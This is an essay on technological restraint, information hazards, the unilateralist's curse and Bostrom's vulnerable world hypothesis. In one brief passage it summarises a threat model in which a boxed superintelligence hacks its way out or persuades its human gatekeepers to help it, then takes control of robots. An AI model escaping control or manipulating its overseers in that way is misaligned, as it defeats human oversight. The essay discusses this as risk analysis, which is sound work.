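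In the abstract of *Technological revolutions*, Bostrom (2007) listed "the problematic role of human agency" among the difficulties of judging a technological revolution in its early stages. Doubting that people can guide technology well is different from believing that its course is fixed. A person may have a large effect on the future and still be unable to tell whether that effect will be good.

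By 2009 Bostrom had stated that his view did not require a strong form of determinism. If history were rerun, he wrote, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time or place, or not at all, with invention proceeding as a slow trickle. In 2019 he wrote that differential technological development is compatible with "plausible forms of technological determinism", because it requires only that people can influence when inventions arrive.

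Economists and historians also ask how much the path of invention depends on accidents. *Are Technologies Inevitable*, an essay on the Progress Forum, gives evidence for both sides. Inventors combine existing ideas, so the number of possible technologies is enormous, and inventors have explored them haphazardly. Some inventions get an early lead by accident and then attract most of the money and users. But only a small share of possible technologies may be useful, and people can probably discover the same regularities in nature by many paths.

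Bostrom's conjecture could hold even if chance largely determined which devices people invented, because it concerns capabilities. People might have developed different engines and keyboards and still had powered transport and fast writing. This is discouraging for attempts to forgo dangerous technologies, since several different inventions might let a small group kill millions of people, and a ban on one device would leave the others.

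### From "it will happen eventually" to "there is no point in abstaining"

People who oppose restraint often run together four claims:

1. Somebody will eventually develop the technology.
2. Somebody will develop it soon.
3. It will arrive just the same if one country, company or scientist abstains.
4. Abstaining is therefore pointless.

The conjecture implies only that somebody will eventually develop the technology. Even that follows only if the conjecture's condition holds and the technology provides an important basic capability that people could not get in another way.

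Bostrom attached no date to the conjecture, so it does not imply that a technology will arrive soon. He asked people who doubted that certain technologies would ever arrive whether they meant not within 50, 200 or 10,000 years. Weavers did without the flying shuttle, a simple device that carries thread across a loom, for about five thousand years before its introduction in 1733. A deliberate delay of that length would have covered most of recorded history.

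Even if a technology is close, one developer can delay its arrival by not working on it. Suppose ten teams are working on it independently, each with a 1 per cent chance of success per year. The expected wait is about ten years, and it rises to about 11 if one team stops. If there are only two teams, each with a 5 per cent chance, the wait rises from about ten years to 20 when one stops. The delay is shorter if the team's staff and money move to its rivals, and longer if the rivals had relied on its published results.

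Abstaining can also change who gets the technology first, as Max More objected in his reply to Joy. That may be a good reason not to abstain, but it is also a reason to think that abstaining makes a large difference. An opponent of restraint cannot consistently raise this objection and claim that abstaining makes no difference.

Even if abstaining made no difference to when the technology arrives or who gets it, it might still serve a purpose. A government that asks others to give up a weapon will persuade few of them while it is building the weapon itself. And developers may be able to make a difference together when none of them can alone. In the example with ten teams, each can say that its own withdrawal would delay the technology by only a year, but if all ten withdrew, nobody would be working on it.

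An essay from the Cosmos Institute uses "technocalvinism" for the belief that technological development is preordained, so nobody is to blame for accelerating a harmful technology. The name refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. The belief goes further than technological determinism, and much further than Bostrom's conjecture. Even if a harmful technology is certain to be developed, people can still be to blame for accelerating it, just as someone who knows that a house will be burgled tonight is still to blame for burgling it.

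### Technologies that people held back

There is more historical evidence for restraint than one might expect. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas defined restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. He distinguished deliberate restraint from mere delay and listed examples of both. He later counted about 160 candidate cases in his survey, many of which needed much more analysis.

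Some of the delays he describes had little to do with danger. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Research on neural networks, the approach behind most current AI, may have lost decades because early hardware and funding favoured a rival approach.

The deliberate cases are more relevant. The table gives some of them, along with whether anyone has gained the capability since.

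| Technology | What happened | Did others obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes they began or considered | Yes, nine states have them |
| Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima | It never left the drawing board | No |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missiles | The United States gave them up | Russia announced one in 2018 |
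| "Death dust", radioactive material spread as a weapon | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned it | Apparently not |
| OGAS, a Soviet computer network | A committee cancelled it | Yes, through the internet |

Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest case in the survey. The governments that gave up their programmes were often capable of finishing them, and the weapons had great military value. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. But the world as a whole did not forgo the bomb, so the case shows that individual states can forgo a weapon and that this can limit how many states have it.

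The years just after 1945 offered a chance to go further. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what writers on AI have learned from nuclear history, cites Zaidi and Dafoe's description of this period as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential people considered giving up the American nuclear monopoly. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed. The review also cites Boudreaux and colleagues for the lesson that rivals are unlikely to think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

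Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, has looked for "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people slowed or abandoned although they seemed to have strong reasons to pursue them. Her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" gives examples from medicine and biology. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. People have also largely refrained from cloning humans or altering their children's genes, without much formal coordination between countries. A Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison, but the general restraint continued.

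### Were these only delays, or cases with little at stake?

A defender of Bostrom's conjecture can say that all this restraint is recent. Nobody has built Teller's bomb in some 70 years, but the conjecture allows for thousands of years, so no historical record could refute it. The American decision to give up nuclear-powered missiles once looked like permanent restraint, but it turned out to have delayed the technology by about half a century. Even so, a delay of that length may be what matters to a government deciding what to do now, particularly if people can use the time to develop a defence.

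The objection that little was lost by holding back is harder to answer. Teller's bomb would have been 200 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded, and it is hard to see what a general could do with it that he could not do with smaller bombs. Armies may have abandoned death dust because they had better weapons. Maas concedes that in some cases the people in charge thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that in others the main cause was political infighting. He finds real concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public opinion in only a few cases.

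Commenting on the survey, Gietelink Oldenziel questioned whether some of its cases were restraint. Maas had suggested that Americans abandoned electric cars early in the twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel thought poor batteries explained this much better, noting that the energy a battery can store for its weight or size rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. He is probably right about the cars, which weakens the claim that preference rather than engineering held them back.

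Maas replies in advance to part of this criticism. People remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, but largely forget the weapons that were never built. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology was never viable, and that governments would otherwise have raced to develop it. So the true number of cases may be higher than the survey suggests.

That is plausible, but to know how common restraint is, we also need to count the technologies that people pursued despite similar worries. A total of 160 cases of restraint would be good reason for hope if there were also 160 cases of pursuit, but much less so if there were 10,000. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper on forecasting AI, has a related problem. It cites the wheel in ancient Mesoamerica as something a civilization could have invented but did not. People there made small wheeled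 figures but did not use wheels for transport, and other civilizations did both. The example shows people having a capability without using it, which Bostrom's conjecture allows.

The survey is more useful for identifying the conditions that favour restraint. Maas mentions long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. A giant bomb has all of these. Gene synthesis has few of them, because each improvement helps drug companies and many laboratories own the equipment. Maas thinks these conditions are also absent or weaker for AI, so he suggests studying restraint there as a backup strategy, without predicting that it would work.

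### How long could a ban last?

Bostrom argued that if civilization has some chance of escaping a cycle of repeated collapse in every period, it will eventually escape, unless that chance falls towards zero quickly enough. The same reasoning applies to a ban's chance of failing.

Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that somebody breaks a ban and develops the technology. If that chance never changes, a breach within 10,000 years is almost certain. But if enforcement improves enough to halve the yearly chance every century, the chance that anyone ever develops the technology is about 18 per cent. If general research instead doubles the yearly chance every century, the ban has about a 78 per cent chance of failing within 400 years.

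The conjecture therefore depends on whether the effort needed to build a forbidden technology falls faster than the ability to detect that effort grows. For AI, *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the trend may soon favour the builders, and that governments could lose the option of restraint even if they widely agree they need it. Most specialized chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on training models efficiently across many separate sites, which could make a forbidden project harder to find. Companies are also racing to automate AI research.

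Nobody knows how far the chips can spread before a ban becomes unenforceable, and governments might find out only when it is too late. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends that they take measures now to keep restraint possible later, even if they have not yet decided to exercise it. Such measures would do little good if Bostrom's conjecture meant that abstaining was pointless, but they make sense if the yearly chance of a breach depends partly on what governments do beforehand.

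## Can dangerous knowledge be kept from spreading?

A ban on a weapon is easier to enforce when few people know how to make the weapon, so anyone who wants to forgo it has a reason to hold back that knowledge too. Bostrom surveyed the ways knowledge can do harm, but he was much less sure what to do about them.

### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He left out false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. Bostrom (2009), in a draft with the same title, had already used this definition, below a line from Ecclesiastes: "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow".

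He classified these hazards both by how the information reaches people and by the harm it does, so one hazard can have two labels. The blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb is a data hazard because of its form, and an enemy hazard if a hostile state might get it. The table lists his six modes of transfer, with an everyday example of each.

| Mode | Where the risk comes from | A harmless example |
|---|---|---|
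| **Data** | Specific details | A child learns the passcode to a parent's phone |
| **Idea** | A general idea without the details | A child hears that standing on a chair helps you reach high shelves |
| **Attention** | Pointing out something people could already know | Somebody puts up a sign saying "Do not press this button" |
| **Template** | An example that others copy | A boy picks up his older brother's table manners |
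| **Signalling** | What an act reveals about the person doing it | A dinner guest looks at her watch, and the host thinks she is bored |
| **Evocation** | The way someone presents the content | A vivid account of a rough ferry crossing makes a listener feel sick |

Bostrom sorted information hazards by effect into six groups: advantages to rivals and enemies, damage to social norms and markets, irrationality and error, harm to states of mind and activities that people value, risks from computer systems, and risks from development. Many types of hazard in these groups have little to do with dangerous technology. For example, a football fan may hear the score before watching the match, or an embarrassing fact may damage someone's reputation. In an extreme case, people might learn so much about their future health from genetic tests that the insurance market collapses.

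### The types that matter for technology

Data hazards are the most obvious. If someone publishes the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, other people no longer have to work it out. But a general idea, such as Bostrom's example of using nuclear fission in a bomb, may be enough for a developer with the right training. An idea that fits into one sentence is also much harder to contain than a blueprint. Even a demonstration helps, because it shows others that their own attempt can succeed. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, however well the United States guarded its blueprints.

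People can also create a hazard by discussing something that is already public. An attacker has to find out which of the countless ways to do harm would work best, and experts who warn about the most dangerous ones do part of that search for him. For this reason *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* omits the citations from one of its paragraphs, arguing that each extra link makes dangerous technical details easier to find. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to an idea by suggesting that it is valuable. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

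Bostrom noted that someone who thinks about existential risks may add to the danger by sharing a good idea. He liked to believe that such research reduced the risks on balance, but gave no argument for this.

Bostrom argued that a country can have a selfish reason to restrain its military research, because its inventions can spread to its enemies. Suppose a country has far better weapons than its rivals but cannot keep secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation ahead. Inventing new generations faster would not widen its lead, and both sides would get more destructive weapons sooner. A country that already had utterly superior conventional weapons might therefore be wrong to rush to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could have done so. He suggested that the leading country should advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

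This argument for delaying a weapon does not require countries to trust one another, but the leading country has to know that it is well ahead. Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first, and Bostrom considered the fear reasonable at the time, though it turned out to be unfounded.

A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people greater capabilities that have bad consequences, regardless of who their current rivals are. Many physicists entered the field for the joy of discovery, and their basic research laid the foundations for atomic bombs that killed perhaps 200,000 people. Bostrom thought their innocence may have been excusable, but he considered researchers who know this history culpable if they assume nothing very bad could come from their own work. He worried about biology in particular because DNA synthesis machines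 were improving and spreading, and the genomes of many extremely dangerous pathogens were already public.

This category covers so much that it is hard to use it to decide what to forgo. Bostrom included medical advances that reduce infant mortality, because they may lead to overpopulation, and noted that a development can carry a risk and still be well worth pursuing. A bioweapon alone draws on virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry. The list of hazards even includes the surveillance technology he had promoted in 2002, because it could help make totalitarian rule permanent.

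The artificial intelligence hazard is a risk that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication, whatever equipment it controls at the start. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that could only exchange text with human gatekeepers. It might hack its way out or persuade people to help it, then take control of robots and develop new technologies. Denying it a body would therefore not be enough to make it safe.

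This fits awkwardly into a classification of information hazards, because the danger comes from what the machine does. Bostrom's summary table lists it among the risks from information technology, but he explains in the text that it mostly belongs with other dangerous technologies. The information hazard comes from research that would help someone build the machine, including work in neuroscience, probability theory and semiconductor physics.

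### Did Bostrom recommend suppression?

In 2011 Bostrom wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because people may still produce and share too little information even after allowing for its dangers. When they do need to act, they can spend less on discovering certain things. Sometimes they should release more information, because the harm comes from knowing only part of the truth.

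Bostrom also warned that secrecy has often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that access to classified information is the chief source of power for many insiders. Kantrowitz argued that a country would do better militarily by being open, at least in peacetime, even if its rivals were not.

The paper ends with two possible policies. Under one, universities would qualify their commitment to the pursuit of truth, and people would decide which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and perhaps which to impede. Scholars tend to favour their own fields, so outsiders would help to decide. A footnote names Joy's essay as a well-known argument for this approach. Under the other policy, people would accept that the truth is sometimes harmful but remain loyal to free inquiry, because attempts to control inquiry are dangerous too. Bostrom thought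 perhaps the strongest reason for such loyalty was itself an information hazard, because allowing convenient exceptions might weaken fragile norms of honesty.

He did not choose between the two policies, and hoped to take up some of these questions in a companion paper.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nearly everybody who knows a secret wants to keep it, one person can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) examined this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, having already described it in a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). When each member of a group can act alone, and each acts on their own judgement of the common good, the group will act too often, even if nobody has bad motives.

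Suppose that releasing a secret would do more harm than good, and that each of the *n* people who know it has an independent chance *p* of misjudging this and releasing it. The chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one releases the secret is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5 per cent, this chance is about 40 per cent when 10 people know the secret and 99 per cent when 100 do.

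| People who know the secret | Chance that somebody releases it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

If 50 people know a dangerous secret, and each is 95 per cent likely to judge correctly that it should be kept, it will still very likely get out. This assumes their mistakes are independent. If they all trained together and have the same blind spots, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of release will be lower.

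The hydrogen bomb is one of the paper's historical cases. Probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and his co-authors thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake. They were more confident that Thomas Austin made one when he released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859.

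The same arithmetic applies when any one member of a group can block something. If a treaty needs every country's signature, each additional country raises the chance that one will misjudge it and refuse. The curse therefore makes relinquishment harder because a single dissenter can either release the knowledge or block the ban. It also complicates Bostrom's 2002 case for using force against a country with a reckless nanotechnology programme. If several powers could attack, the one with the highest estimate of the danger would be the most likely to do so, even if the others were right to wait.

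Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the group's bias. They described three ways of doing this.

1. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not produce agreement, and it is little use when sharing the information is the act in dispute.
2. Each person can discount their own judgement, as a careful bidder at an auction does, knowing that the winner has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In the paper's example, where a typical error is one unit, each of two people should act only if the benefit seems greater than 0.54 units. With four people the threshold is one unit.
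3. People can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws, holding a majority vote or imagining how such a vote would go.

In the example with ten people, requiring a majority would cut the chance of a wrongful release from 40 per cent to about three in a million, provided that their errors were independent. American microbiologists set a precedent for this kind of collective decision in 1974, when they suspended their gene-splicing research until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February.

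It is less clear who should vote. If only those able to act take part, people who considered acquiring a technology and decided it was too dangerous have no say in whether others use it. The paper raises this problem but does not settle it.

A more general objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret account of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that the principle might not have improved history, a point that the forum critique *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up. But they answered that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures. They also suggested that scholars used to be so deferential that the curse pushed them towards the right amount of independence, whereas scientists now win prizes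 for originality.

These answers are plausible but hard to test. For weapons that could kill everyone, a bigger problem is that the historical record contains only mistakes that people survived. For example, the United States could have recovered if Ellsberg had been wrong.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that institutions often manage the problem already. For example, a researcher who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug does little harm, because later tests look for side effects. He thought the curse mattered most where such checks are missing, which he expected with rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Most of the dangers that worried Bostrom have all three features.

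### The warner's dilemma

Somebody who discovers a dangerous technology may be unable to warn people without spreading knowledge of how to make it. Bostrom illustrated this in 2019 by imagining that the physicist Leo Szilard had found an easy way to make nuclear bombs. If Szilard asks his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, few will agree. If he explains, more people will know the secret. The real Szilard persuaded some physicists to withhold work on nuclear fission before the Manhattan Project began, but others wanted to publish in journals or regarded openness as sacred.

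Whether a warning helps depends on who receives it. Suppose 20 researchers are so close to a discovery that each has a 2 per cent chance of making and publishing it this year. The chance that at least one does so is 33 per cent. If warning all of them cuts each person's chance of revealing it to 1 per cent, the overall chance of disclosure falls to 18 per cent. But a ban also requires legislators, officials and inspectors, who would never have made the discovery. If 200 of them need to know the secret and each also has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the overall chance rises to 89 per cent.

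Keeping dangerous knowledge secret is particularly difficult under relinquishment. An army can confine a weapon's design to a few people with security clearance because nobody else has to do anything about it, but people who are supposed to avoid a line of research need some idea of what to avoid.

Engineers may not need to know the details of a dangerous technology to avoid building it. They can follow the Foresight Institute's rule against machines that replicate in a natural environment, for example, without learning how to make one. This works when the idea is already public and the details are the hard part. When the idea itself is the danger, a precise rule reveals it. A government could hide the idea inside a broader ban, perhaps on a whole branch of physics, but that would block a lot more useful research. Bostrom also expected the excluded physicists to speculate about the reason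 until some of them worked it out.

Publicly renouncing a weapon can also draw attention to it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that when states repudiated biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan learned that Western powers thought them useful, and this inspired the programme it used in the Second World War. They add that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. It is difficult to know what Japan or al-Qaeda would have done otherwise, and the protocol may have restrained other countries.

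### The arguments over secrecy

Supporters of openness argue that it helps defenders because more people can work on countermeasures. Lewis and colleagues give an example from 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. This also severely limited the number of groups that could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results indicated that existing antitoxins did work, so secrecy had allowed an exaggerated estimate of the danger to persist.

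The argument is weaker when attackers can use the information sooner than defenders can. It also depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. Lewis and colleagues thought the botulinum toxin was more likely to become a weapon of terror than to cause a global catastrophe, so they saw a good case for at least limited disclosure. They thought publishing the mousepox experiment needed a stronger justification, because it raised the possibility of a vaccine-resistant smallpox that could threaten civilization. The Australian government had reasoned that publication was safer, because another group might otherwise make a similar virus without realizing the danger. Some experts also welcomed the paper because it prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

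Another objection is that people who control secrets escape accountability. Howard Morland, who wrote the article in *The Progressive*, argued that when a few designated experts can put topics off-limits, the nuclear establishment can continue business as usual. This is a serious objection to secret relinquishment, because if a government bans a field without saying why, citizens cannot tell whether the ban is meant to protect them or the government.

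Independent review might reduce this problem. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for research on AI safety and a procedure for ruling on possible information hazards. Outside reviewers could then check a decision to withhold information without the information becoming public. But each reviewer would have to know the secret and might reveal it.

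In 2019 Bostrom doubted, mainly for practical reasons, that dangerous knowledge could be kept from spreading. He called censorship "at best a stopgap measure", because it cannot stop other people from rediscovering what someone has withheld. An author rejected by one journal can find another with lower standards or post the work online. In 2011 an American advisory board recommended against publishing two studies of how a bird flu virus could become contagious among mammals. Bostrom thought the controversy might have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. He allowed that secrecy may succeed more often than it appears to, since successful attempts might not enter the public record.

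The risk of rediscovery is a weaker objection to secrecy when the people most likely to misuse the information could not discover it themselves. Lewis and colleagues argue that if there are only a few sophisticated bad actors, sharing a fact that is easy to discover does little harm, since they probably know it already. If there are many unsophisticated ones, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery. Secrecy could therefore do more against the small groups that worried Joy than against hostile states. Even temporary secrecy is valuable if a defence is on its way.

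There are also options between publishing knowledge and hiding it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems that can quickly generate scientific knowledge could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible. It suggests a range of "structured access" arrangements that would let scientists collaborate widely while limiting the spread of capabilities that could also be used for harm.

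Lewis and colleagues recommend thinking about the hazard before doing the experiment, when there is no result to leak. Another group at the mousepox researchers' institution thought people could have predicted the result and nobody should have attempted the work. But a reviewer would have had to recognize the danger and be willing to explain it to the researchers.

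## What does the urn of inventions show, and what does the vulnerable world hypothesis claim?

Secrecy cannot stop other people from rediscovering a dangerous idea, so a great deal depends on which ideas there are to find. Bostrom's 2019 paper compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and grey balls are moderately harmful or do both good and harm. So far people have drawn mostly white balls and some grey ones, and Bostrom thinks the effect has been overwhelmingly positive. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries.

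A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet. Bostrom argues that if the urn contains one and research continues, people will eventually draw it and be unable to put it back, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent."

Bostrom posted a draft that already included the urn on his website in 2018, and Xiaohu Zhu translated the draft into Chinese as *弱势世界假设* (Bostrom 2018). Some replies to the paper therefore predate its published version.

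An invention is a black ball only if it destroys its own inventors. European ships and weapons were ruinous for the peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, but those peoples had not invented them. Bostrom's closest human examples are local populations, such as the people of Easter Island, who may have cut down their own forests and then collapsed, though some archaeologists dispute this. He also compares inventions with adaptations in other species, such as the inbred social colonies of some spiders, which may help the spiders at first but lead to extinction later.

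Bostrom uses the word "technology" very broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies. A black ball need not be a machine.

The simple version of the metaphor is discouraging for anyone who wants to forgo a particular technology. Nobody can see a ball's colour before drawing it, so the only way to be sure of leaving the black one in the urn is to stop drawing.

### Easy nukes

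In his main illustration, Bostrom imagines that one fact about physics had been different. On 12 September 1933, Leo Szilard read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

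Szilard could first try to persuade other physicists not to publish, but he would have to either give no reason or spread the secret. Even if he succeeded for a while, progress in physics would eventually put the idea within reach of any inventive student.

Szilard could then go to the government. In reality, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, and the United States built the bomb as quickly as it could. Bostrom imagines that Roosevelt instead tries to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The ban would face legal and political challenges, and the government could not explain it publicly. It would close every university physics department and put many people out of work. Some of them would guess the secret, and somebody would tell a colleague or publish it in protest. Careless employees and foreign spies would also leak it. Even a perfect ban in the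 United States would not stop scientists elsewhere from making the same discovery.

The last resort is to remove the materials. People could hardly live without metal, so the government would have to target glass and sources of electricity. It could ban glass production and confiscate windows, but broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time, and some people would hide batteries. Bostrom thinks such measures would probably get enough political support only after several cities had been destroyed. By then extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would be setting off more bombs.

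In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under a regime of informers, police raids and summary executions. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. Even then, the survivors would remember how to make one, and the danger would return when they relearned how to make glass and generators.

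The responses fail because Bostrom combines a simple idea, materials available everywhere, and a weapon that one person can build. If any of these were different, one of the responses might work. In the real world the materials are scarce, which helps explain why so few states have nuclear weapons and why, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. The thought experiment therefore shows that such an invention would be disastrous, but gives no reason to think one exists.

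Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) gives some reasons to take the possibility seriously. At about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity with the same energy as a one-kiloton nuclear explosion would cost around $50,000, while the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money. The expense comes from the materials and the knowledge, and it was not obvious in advance that a bomb would need so much of either.

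Expertise in older weapons did not help predict whether the atomic bomb would work. William Leahy, a senior American admiral in the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, but he predicted that the bomb would never go off.

Nielsen also sketches a planet where a disaster like this could happen under the known laws of physics. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its deserts consist of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants would never have seen a fire. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and a strong spark to start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example still shows how ignorance could protect a civilization without its knowing.

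### The exact hypothesis

Bostrom first states the vulnerable world hypothesis informally, as the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. He then defines it more precisely as the claim that, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

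The precise version of the hypothesis is broader than the urn metaphor. Its "set of capabilities" can be a combination of inventions, none of which is dangerous alone, whereas the urn suggests a single dangerous invention. It also requires only that civilization be devastated, while a black ball destroys it.

The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for a world much like the present one. It has three features:

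1. **Limited preventive policing.** Governments cannot make it virtually impossible for individuals and small groups to do something illegal, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it.
2. **Limited global governance.** There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

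International relations theorists use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's condition also covers states' incomplete control within their own borders. Even well-run countries fail to prevent some murders, and they survive because a single murderer can do only limited harm. If every murderer could destroy a city, the same rate of failure would be catastrophic.

The word "sufficiently" means that people need not remove all three features. How far they would have to go depends on the danger. Easy nukes are dangerous because small groups could use them, while other vulnerabilities arise from the incentives of powerful states or from huge numbers of people each doing slight harm.

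Civilizational devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion. Bostrom notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. He adds that the Great Depression shrank the world economy by about 15 per cent at most, and most of the lost output returned within a few years.

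"Extremely likely" is the least precise part of the hypothesis, because Bostrom gives neither a probability nor a period. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of a nuclear war that killed 15 per cent of humanity, and nobody ever found a defence, the chance of such a war within 300 years would be about 95 per cent. If that counts as extremely likely, people may have attained the relevant capabilities in the twentieth century. But Bostrom counts the real atomic bomb as a grey ball, so he presumably has a faster danger in mind. Someone using the hypothesis to decide how much freedom to give up would need to know how soon the devastation is likely to happen.

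A vulnerability can also end. In the easy nukes story, it would end if people found an affordable way to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or lost the ability to make the bombs. Bostrom stresses that the hypothesis does not imply civilization is doomed, since people might still leave the semi-anarchic condition in time.

### The existential-risk version

Bostrom also defines a stronger version, under which some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe. Easy nukes might support only the ordinary hypothesis. Destroying a few hundred cities would meet the 15 per cent threshold, but humanity would not have permanently lost its potential if the survivors eventually rebuilt civilization.

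Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he is asking whether the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in how the world is run, and lesser catastrophes could be. He argues that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

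The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy but weakens one possible argument for drastic measures. Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximize the chance of avoiding existential disaster, so someone who follows it would care about a recoverable devastation mainly because it might make an unrecoverable one more likely. The argument for preventing a recoverable devastation has to rest on the deaths and suffering themselves, which most people would find reason enough.

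Bostrom does not claim that either version of the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He calls its truth an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be "at all confident" that it is false. Even a 10 per cent chance that it is true could justify expensive precautions. He wants the concept to help people notice considerations they might otherwise miss.

### Have people just been lucky?

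According to Bostrom, humanity has avoided a black ball so far, but not through careful or wise technology policy. "We have just been lucky."

If each draw has the same chance *p* of producing a black ball, the chance of drawing none in *n* draws is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance per draw | None in 100 draws | None in 1,000 draws | None in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
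| 1% | 37% | Less than 0.01% | Practically zero |

If people have made 1,000 draws, each with a 1 per cent chance of a black ball, they were extraordinarily lucky to survive, so it is much more reasonable to conclude that the chance was lower. If it was 0.1 per cent, they needed only a little luck, but there would still be a 63 per cent chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 draws. Having drawn no black ball so far is therefore good evidence against a high risk per invention, but poor evidence that the long run is safe.

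We would also expect this record if the urn contained no black ball, in which case luck would not explain it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment on Bostrom's paper, Ćirković remarks that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science.

It is also unclear what counts as a draw. Thousands of improvements to kettles and bicycles may have carried no risk. If only inventions that release some new kind of force count, there may have been about ten. Even if each of those carried a 10 per cent risk, there would be a 35 per cent chance of drawing no black ball.

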